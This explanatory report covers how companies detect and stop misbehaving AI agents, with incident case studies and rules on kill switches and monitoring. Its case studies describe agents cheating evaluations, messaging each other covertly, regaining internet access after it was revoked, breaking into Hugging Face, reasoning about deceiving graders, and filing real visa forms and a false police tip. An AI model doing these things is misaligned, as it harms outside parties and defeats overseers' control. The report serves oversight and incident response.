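Inside a company, the gap may begin when an employee installs an agent without asking. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) studies how to find such agents on work computers. According to the documentation for local MCP servers, a server runs with the permissions of the user's account. If an employee in the refund company's accounts department installs one, the agent may be able to do whatever that employee can, and the accounting system may record its actions under the employee's name. The company's monitor for the refund agent would not detect any of this.

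Such an agent's configuration files remain on the computer even when it is not running. While it works, it often appears as a group of connected programs: the agent, its MCP servers and the browsers or command lines that they control. The IT department can look for these files and programs to list the agents in use and the tools each one can reach. It needs that list before it can decide which agents to monitor.

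## Incidents and how they were noticed

If an employee in the refund company's accounts department installs an unapproved agent, the company will probably first learn of it when a payment goes wrong. Incident reports record such discoveries, and the better ones include enough dates to show how long a deviation lasted before anybody acted on it. Published accounts of four incidents between 2023 and 2026 show roughly when the first usable signal appeared, who noticed, when someone contained the problem and when outsiders learned of it. For three of the incidents, they also show when the deviation began. The delay before the first signal depends mostly on what the monitors cover, and the further delay before someone understands that signal depends mostly on staff and procedures.

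A robotaxi collision and an espionage campaign involved systems in public use. The breach of Hugging Face and a series of visa applications on a live government site happened while developers were testing their models.

### A fallback that worsened an injury

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. The taxi ran her over, detected a person and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and severely injured her.

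Pulling over is a fallback, and after a minor side impact it is a sensible one because it clears the lane. Here the car detected almost at once that something was wrong, but the harm came from choosing the response based on a single classification. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to a side impact and 5% to someone being under the car. If blocking the lane counts as 1 unit of harm and dragging a person as 1,000, staying put causes 1 unit of harm and pulling over causes an expected 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. With these numbers, pulling over is better only if the chance of a person under the car is below 1 in 1,000.

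People at the scene found signs of the dragging that night. Cruise sent a safety team and contractors, who took over 100 photos and videos. According to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), one of them reported blood and pieces of skin on the ground and photographed a trail of blood along the street.

Regulators got a less complete account. In meetings on 3 October, Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the pullover. Transmission problems made that part hard or impossible for regulators to see, and Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Early on, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

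California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis* attributes the suspension to the details Cruise left out of its first meetings. Cruise's driverless service later stopped in all its markets and the company's chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In December, the state's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to explain the omissions in its original accident report, according to InsideEVs.

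The car had therefore stopped within moments, but Cruise still had permission to run driverless cars in California for another 22 days. Those cars presumably ran the same software, so a fallback that failed in one could fail in the others. Similarly, if the refund company's agent responded to a failed payment by paying again, it would do so in every session with a failed payment, and stopping one session would not be enough.

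Most of the detail about Cruise's conduct comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm found "a fundamental misapprehension" of Cruise's obligations to the public, but the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to deceive regulators in the meetings of 3 October. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Smith also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to the federal road safety regulator, so the omissions varied between authorities and over time.

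### Espionage through customer accounts

Cruise's car met an unfamiliar situation by accident, but in September 2025 Anthropic found people deliberately using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

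Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse by customers, detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. A handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic published its account in November.

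The attackers had presented their requests as legitimate security testing. A monitor that reads one session at a time has trouble with this, because honest security testers make many of the same requests. Looking at the whole account can help. Suppose a share π of accounts belongs to attackers, and some feature is r times as common in attackers' sessions as in honest ones. If sessions are independent and all n sessions from one account have the feature, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

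$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times r^{n}$$

A signal that is of little use in one session can be nearly conclusive over a few weeks. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and a feature is twice as common in attackers' sessions, one session with the feature gives odds of about 1 to 5,000 that the account is an attacker's. Ten such sessions give odds of about 1 to 10, and 20 give about 105 to 1.

However, assuming that sessions are independent overstates the evidence they provide. An honest security tester may show the feature in every session as part of the job, in which case further sessions add little evidence. Attackers can also spread 20 sessions over ten accounts, which keeps the odds for each account at about 1 to 2,500.

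This is the only one of the four incidents in which the company's own monitoring of a product in public use uncovered the problem and led to containment. Its timeline is also the least certain. Anthropic's account starts with the detection and gives no detection delay, so an attacker may have been active for days or months beforehand.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got online, guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions, broke into parts of its production systems, and took internal data and four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running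 GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

The technical report by OpenAI has an unusually full record of the warnings before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and cases of forbidden internet access | The exchange of messages continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that stopping the run is not required |
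| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the shared service unavailable, and monitoring raises a second alarm | Staff take the service offline, revoke the agents' access and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | On 17 July, OpenAI asks as a customer whether the incident affected its data |
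| 19 July | The security tool raises an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate |
| 20 July | The two companies find matching evidence | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | By 25 July, OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff investigated it, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. After the second alarm they did much more, but tests resumed within two days and agents were back online within hours of the next midnight. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

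OpenAI finally discovered the Hugging Face breach because of an alarm about separate attacks on its own systems. Agents had been carrying out these attacks for weeks, and a further round set off the security tool six days after the breach had ended. If the attacks had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found traces of an OpenAI system. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report from 24 July in which sources said that OpenAI did not notice the breach for a week, which fits the official dates.

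The detection delay depends on which event counts as the start. The alarm on 19 July came about 8 days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, 11 days after the agents returned to the internet, and 54 days after the team's observation in May. Hugging Face dates the first action it could recover to 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which gives a delay of about 10 days. A company that wants to compare its incidents over time has to define the start the same way each time, because a later starting point makes the delay look shorter.

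### Would a monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had mainly used them on the coding agents its staff use, which are the agents covered by the figures it released in March. Research workloads such as this evaluation had much less coverage. OpenAI has since expanded the system and says the current version would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach.

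The claim is plausible. OpenAI searched its old records and found that the models had been very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. A written plan to cheat has far fewer innocent explanations than unusual network traffic does.

But this is an easy test. OpenAI improved its searches for this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor's success on the same incident is like a signature detecting the attack it was derived from. The claim also does not include a false-alarm rate. A monitor that alerted the security team about every tenth evaluation would have caught this incident too, but staff would soon have stopped reading its alerts.

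Paging someone would also not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the evaluation continued. A day's notice prevents a breach only if the person paged has better evidence than the on-call staff had in June, or a stricter rule about when to stop the evaluation.

The records point to another possible signal. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

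$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

An agent could also be more likely to join in after more reasoning. A monitor could look more closely at sessions in which an agent has worked for a long time without progress. The refund company, for example, might check any session in which the agent has failed to find an order five times and is still trying. This rule needs no access to the model, but it would miss an agent that takes an unapproved shortcut on its first attempt.

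### Visa applications nobody intended to file

In Anthropic's visa incident, the agent also could not complete its task as planned. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice version of a government form. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that when the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model submitted incomplete applications on the US State Department's live website.

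It did so once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

The direct harm was therefore small, but the first application went undetected for about four months. The other 19 applications came after the first was already in Anthropic's records. A simple rule could have raised an alarm in May, for example one that flagged any form sent to an address other than the practice site. This rule would not have required judging the model's intentions or the form's content.

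Anthropic began auditing its own records in July and found both the applications and a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, where a filter had marked it as spam.

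Anthropic had forbidden this model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions fails to cover any harmful action its writer overlooked. If the writer of a list of permitted actions, like the operational envelope described earlier, overlooks something, the monitor usually just raises a false alarm about a harmless action missing from the list.

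Anthropic found other incidents by searching its records too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during security tests. The search found four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

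A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could easily have misjudged these sessions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. A monitor that accepted this belief would have concluded that the agent was carrying out a permitted exercise. The monitor also needs a record of where the agent's traffic actually goes.

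### From tests to public use

The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications did not happen in public deployment, so they do not show how often customers' agents do such things. Test conditions can make misconduct more likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial coding agent could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems to under 1% of the level in its tests. That product also uses a second model to review risky actions, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each breach session OpenAI examined.

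A hundredfold reduction in the rate of incidents matters a great deal, but public use can still produce more incidents than testing because it involves far more sessions. To illustrate with invented rates, if one test session in 1,000 goes wrong, 100,000 sessions produce 100 incidents. A product with 100 million public sessions would produce 1,000 incidents even at a rate of one in 100,000.

The conditions that preceded these incidents also occur outside tests. Web pages fail to load, databases go down, and customers ask for things that an agent cannot do. According to ABC News, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it disclosed "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Companies pay for agents partly because agents find another way when the first one fails. If the refund agent's order database is unavailable, a helpful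 agent would look for the order number in the customer's earlier emails rather than guess it.

The developers also controlled the models, kept detailed records and employed security specialists, advantages the refund company lacks. If an application on a government website can go unnoticed for four months under those conditions, a company with incomplete logs and no security team should not take a month without detected problems as evidence that its agent is behaving well.

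### Gaps, ignored signals and outsiders

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic occurred in activities that the companies monitored less closely than others. At OpenAI this was a research workload, and at Anthropic it was automated testing with live internet access. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The refund company could have the same problem with a trial version of its agent, because staff may leave monitoring off for a trial even though the agent can send real emails and perhaps make real payments.

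Better coverage would not have solved the problem of signals that different people held separately. In May, one team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages. In June, on-call staff saw the network activity and linked it to the messages, but considered it part of the evaluation. In July, responders found a serious compromise of the shared service. Together these observations described agents that were cooperating to get around their restrictions, yet the leaders who handled the second alarm did not see that pattern. At Cruise, people at the scene had evidence of the dragging on the first night, but the authorities did not all receive it. (Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital also failed to act on automatic warnings in 2012, before a software fault caused enormous losses.)

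One remedy is to file alarms by agent or task, so that whoever receives a second alarm automatically sees the first and the reason someone gave for closing it. They need to see the reason because it may no longer hold. "This is only the evaluation" explained where the activity on 27 June came from, but not why an evaluation would produce it.

Outsiders were an unreliable backup for a company's own monitoring. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it three days before OpenAI's decisive alarm, but it has a security team and the breach was serious. The State Department and the Philadelphia police each had a record of what the models had submitted from the moment it arrived. Neither knew that an AI model had sent it, and nobody has a reason to investigate a false tip in a spam folder. People affected by an agent's mistakes are most likely to notice them when the harm is large,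 and a company would want to catch those mistakes earlier.

Even Hugging Face had not identified the source on its own when it published. The companies made the connection after OpenAI found credentials that its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Each company had held part of the evidence for days. Similarly, the refund company could find an odd payment while the receiving bank investigates an odd deposit, and neither would understand the fraud until one contacted the other.

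### The limits of case reports

Published incidents include only cases that somebody noticed, as do the recorded incidents that OpenAI uses to evaluate its monitors. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026 and says it disrupted the activity in each case. The report is a useful record of attackers' methods, but it does not show that Anthropic stops all misuse.

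Reviews include only incidents that someone has noticed, which also makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents are noticed within a month and the other half after a year. A review six months after agents come into use would include only incidents from the first half, so every delay in it would be under a month. The four-month delay in the visa case may look long mainly because most longer delays have not yet ended.

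Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved, which have the best records but also the most to lose. Outside checks help to varying degrees. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and arranged for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour independently. Anthropic's public report did not name the agency that received the forms, but Axios reporters got the number of applications from a State Department official.

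The reports also lack a comparison group, because incident reports rarely include alarms that staff dismissed without consequences. Without those alarms, it is hard to judge fairly whether staff should have stopped the evaluation after the alarm of 27 June, even if stopping looks like the obvious choice in hindsight. Suppose OpenAI's security tool raises 200 similar alarms a year and only one precedes a breach. Staff would then be right to let the run continue 199 times out of 200, and the case for stopping would depend on how much worse a breach is than an interruption. The refund company can collect this information about its own agent by recording every alarm, the decision that followed and what happened next, including near misses.

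These four incidents cannot show that one kind of monitoring works better than another. Account monitoring found the espionage campaign, while network monitoring did not detect the Hugging Face breach until it was over, but the two faced different problems, and nobody knows how many other campaigns account monitoring has missed. The incidents are much better evidence that a particular failure is possible and of which stages took the most time.

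In the comparison below, containment means the first step that stopped the problem from recurring, at least for a time. That step can come long after the original event ended.

| | Cruise collision | Espionage through Claude | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Public use | Public use | Internal test | Internal test |
| Deviation began | 2 October 2023 | Before mid-September 2025, exact date unknown | Misuse of a shared service by May 2026; breach from 11 July | May 2026 |
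| First known signal | The car detected a collision at once; people at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night | Suspicious account activity in mid-September | A team saw agents' messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May | Anthropic's own record of the first application, in May |
| Who noticed | Cruise's team at the scene | Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's security staff on 19–20 July | Anthropic's auditors in late September |
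| Containment | California suspended the driverless permits on 24 October | Anthropic banned accounts over about ten days | OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July | Anthropic had switched off live internet access in internal tests by 9 October |
| Disclosure | Incomplete from 3 October; Quinn Emanuel's report in January 2024 | November 2025 | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | State Department on 8 October, public on 9 October |

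## Stopping, limiting and restoring an agent: practice and official requirements

When OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm on 27 June 2026, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They could have taken a step short of stopping it, such as cutting the agents' network access or asking someone senior to decide. A company that prepares no intermediate responses will usually carry on after an alarm, because most alarms are false and stopping everything is disruptive. Intermediate responses are less disruptive than a full stop, but they leave the agent more able to do damage if the alarm is real.

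### Asking a person

The mildest response is to make the agent wait until a person approves its next step. Suppose a reviewer at the refund company costs 30 euros an hour and spends five minutes on each alarm, so each review costs 2.50 euros. Slightly under 2% of the alarms are real. If missing a real one would cost the company 150 euros, and the reviewer always recognises real alarms, a review saves 2.80 euros on average, slightly more than it costs. If the loss would be only 40 euros, the average saving is 0.75 euros, less than the cost of the review. The company should therefore send large refunds to a person and small ones to a cheaper second check.

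Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when no reviewer answers. In fraud screening, treating silence as approval will let fraud through at night, while treating it as refusal makes honest customers wait until morning, which is annoying but does little harm. For a moving vehicle, waiting can be the most dangerous choice. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it cannot delay a decision while a remote operator reads a message.

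A reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation may approve a bad payment, because the explanation can leave out important details, as GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did in Epoch AI's test. The refund company's review screen should take the amount, order and account number directly from the company's records.

### Withdrawing tools and credentials

Staff can also leave the agent running but remove a tool or the credentials (passwords and digital keys) it needs to use one. Without its payment tool, the refund agent could still look up orders and draft replies. At a NIST workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) advised companies to prepare by working out how much damage each account used by software could do to the business. Each account should have a human owner, and staff should have instructions for revoking credentials, ordered by their importance to the business.

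Revoking a credential can itself cause damage. If the warehouse software uses the same account as the refund agent, parcels stop going out. If the agent loses access after cancelling an order but before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Revocation may also take effect late, because many systems issue temporary passes that stay valid until they expire. If a pass lasts an hour, the agent could keep making payments for up to an hour after staff revoke its password.

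An agent that works around obstacles may find another way to get access. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of losing access to the shared service in July. Staff should therefore test whether the agent has lost access, for instance by trying the old credentials.

### Switching to a simple controller

Cruise's taxi showed that a fallback can be dangerous when it depends on a single classification. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more cautious design, called Simplex, for systems such as aircraft.

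Simplex has an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, and a simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly. A small decision program monitors the state of the whole system and leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over and keep everything safe. The program does not have to determine whether the advanced controller has met an unfamiliar input, suffered an attack or made a mistake, so it avoids most of the difficulty of detecting them.

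Suppose a warehouse robot drives at speed v towards a wall. Its simple controller can only brake, with deceleration b, and takes over after a delay τ. The decision program has to switch at a distance of

$$d = v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 3 metres with a delay of half a second and 6 metres with a delay of two seconds. A slow switch therefore makes the decision program interrupt the advanced controller more often, including many times when the controller would have turned away from the wall by itself.

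For the refund agent, the simple controller could be an ordinary program that pays only when the warehouse has scanned the returned item, pays only the price of that item and sends everything else to a person. Suppose the company will accept at most 10,000 euros of unreviewed refunds, and the agent can pay out at most 50 euros a second. If switching to the controller takes 35 seconds, the agent can pay out another 1,750 euros in that time, so the switch has to start by the time unreviewed refunds reach 8,250 euros. If switching takes ten minutes, the agent could pay out another 30,000 euros, so no threshold would keep the total within the limit and the company would have to slow the agent down.

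The comparison with the robot is limited because braking brings the robot to a safe state, but switching off refunds does not bring back money that has already left. Some harms, such as sending one customer's address to another, have no running total to monitor. The two controllers must also not share a weakness. If both read account numbers from the same corrupted database, switching controllers does not help. The simple program also serves customers worse, so an attacker could trigger the switch to create a backlog.

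### Going back to an earlier version

When trouble starts soon after an update, undoing the update works only if the earlier version is safe under current conditions. The refund company might restore last month's model but leave the agent's notes in place, including the ones that explain how to get a rejected payment through the accounting system. The old version may also lack recent security fixes, and the vendor may no longer offer it.

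Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, made its situation worse this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once activated this function, so new orders that reached the eighth server turned it on. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

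The first warnings came in emails from an internal system, starting around 8 a.m., about 90 minutes before the market opened. The system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the trading software and named the old function in an error message. Knight had not intended such emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions also relied on people to watch it and raised no automatic alarms.

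During the trading, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. The staff had reasonably suspected the newest change, but removing it restored the version that contained the fault. They also had little written guidance for responding to such an incident.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends testing a revised or replacement system for the harm that has just occurred and checking the systems that feed it or depend on it. At Knight, even a short test with that morning's orders would probably have exposed the problem. But a firm losing millions of dollars a minute needs to stop trading before it takes time to run tests.

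### Halting everything

A complete halt prevents new actions but can leave old ones unfinished. When Knight's trading stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it still had to obtain. A halt also ends any protection the system provided, as happened at the hospitals that switched off their sepsis alerts.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them within 35 seconds of the decision. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor or staff member first marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because this software keeps a temporary copy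 of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

This design works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. However, it cuts off only the model's output, so a script the agent has already started on another computer may keep running, and a payment already sent will still arrive.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models refuse all the requests it covers, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where an unnecessary pause mostly wastes time and money, but it would be a bad design for a car's steering. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company has other ways to take its public services offline, so the 35 seconds do not apply to a customer's agent.

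### What happens before the halt

Thirty-five seconds is a long time for a large group of agents. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. If each agent takes one action every five seconds, the number of actions before the halt is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{5}\times 35=70{,}000$$

The delay before anyone orders a stop can matter far more. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. At the pace assumed above, 10,000 agents would take 18 million actions in two and a half hours. *Après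 les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) gives an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

Control Room shortens only the last part of this sequence, unless software can also give the order, as it can in some cases. OpenAI's monitors can pause a job themselves if the risk seems high enough, and the company now automatically stops a research job when it detects that a frontier model has reached the internet.

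Automatic halts are a poor response to weaker signals. If the refund company's monitor halted the agent at each of its 14 daily alarms, and every restart took half an hour, the agent would be down for seven hours a day, nearly always because of a false alarm. An internet connection from a research job that should be offline is a much clearer signal, so OpenAI can accept the occasional unnecessary stop.

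### Kill functions and alerts in trading

Financial regulators had to deal with fast automated systems well before AI agents existed. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls that keep orders within preset limits. It fined Knight $12 million in its first case under this rule. An order limit would have helped Knight more than a fast halt, because its losses averaged about $170,000 a second. Even with a system that stopped everything in 35 seconds, it would have lost around $6 million.

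The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does.

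During trading hours, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must come within five seconds of the event that causes them, and the firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible. These rules address Knight's problem with the emails by making particular people responsible for responding. Once an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must also disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

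Stopping an algorithm can also cause harm, so the Regulation requires firms to be able to shut one down without creating disorderly trading, and to test their plans for doing so every year. The kill function cannot undo completed trades, so someone still has to sell the unwanted shares.

Most of these rules would suit the refund agent. The company could have the payment program block further refunds after 20 in an hour until an employee releases them, and give two people the ability to stop the agent. The five-second deadline is harder to apply. A computer can immediately detect that an order exceeds a limit, but a person may need several minutes to decide whether an agent's unusual sequence of look-ups is a problem.

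### Control measures in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically record events that help people recognise risks and monitor how the systems operate. Companies that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The people who received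 the emails at Knight Capital lacked that training and authority in practice.

Article 15 of the Act covers robustness and security. Systems must cope with errors and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans, and must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The attacks it lists include manipulated training data and adversarial inputs. Instructions hidden in an email are clearly an outsider's attempt to change what a system does, though the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

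The EU planned to apply these requirements from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit might.

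The EU AI Act sets no maximum time for stopping a system and no minimum detection rate for attacks. It covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, whereas trading algorithms all do roughly the same thing, so one set of numerical limits can fit them. The Act's flexibility makes its requirements harder to check, because a stop button that takes two hours to work might satisfy an inspector in one setting and be useless in another.

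### Ten voluntary practices in the United States

US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In October, three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI" (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The guidance is mainly for developers who train and evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

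The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls and measures can be implicit. This matters for cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was plainly outside the task even though no instruction ruled out submitting forms. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

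An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hidden instruction in an email makes the refund agent pay a stranger, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, and the attack is not primarily a control incident. If the agent finds an old password in a customer's file and uses it to get around a blocked payment, that is a control incident. If staff discover that the agent could have read the password but never did, that is a near miss.

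Classifying attacks separately from an agent's own violations helps a company decide what to fix. A company that suffers many prompt injections needs to protect what its agent reads, while one whose agent breaks rules unprompted may need a different model or tighter restrictions. A combined count would rise whenever attackers became more active, even if the agents had not changed.

But the two can look identical at first. The payment log shows only that money went to an unknown account, and staff have to find the email and the agent's reasoning to tell why. They should therefore stop the payments first and classify the event later. Some cases will remain mixed, for example if an injection asks for a 40-euro refund and the agent then breaks the 200-euro limit unprompted. The definition also fits unfamiliar inputs poorly, because an agent that misreads the wholesaler's form and pays too much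 may not have compromised any control.

The ten practices cover five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
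| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

To prepare, developers should give agents only the access their tasks require, restrict them to a list of permitted network addresses, and limit communication between them. Developers should also look for places where agents could leave notes for each other, copy a model or run one without monitoring. They should write a policy for responding to particular scenarios and use software to enforce it automatically. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which is a realistic assumption after the Hugging Face breach.

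The agencies also recommend severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than established security firms. However, OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike after the breach.

The guidance warns developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies were relying almost entirely on AI because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Automatic checks based on fixed rules or network logs can supplement AI monitors without giving people much more to read.

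**Respond.** Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. The agencies recommend single-use computers, which the developer discards after each task so that agents cannot hide anything on them. If the developer has not copied a computer's records before discarding it, they are lost. Amazon Web Services warned at the NIST workshop that its customers often lack records of prompts, answers, model versions and agents' decisions, and that nobody can create them after an incident. The refund company should send its logs to separate storage as the agent works, so that a halt or rebuild cannot erase them.

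The October guidance advises developers to confirm that containment works before restarting anything, and to have executives decide on pauses and restarts after being briefed on the risks. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI became more cautious about restarting. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some training for two weeks in August, then held back its largest planned runs while smaller ones continued. After the incident of 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

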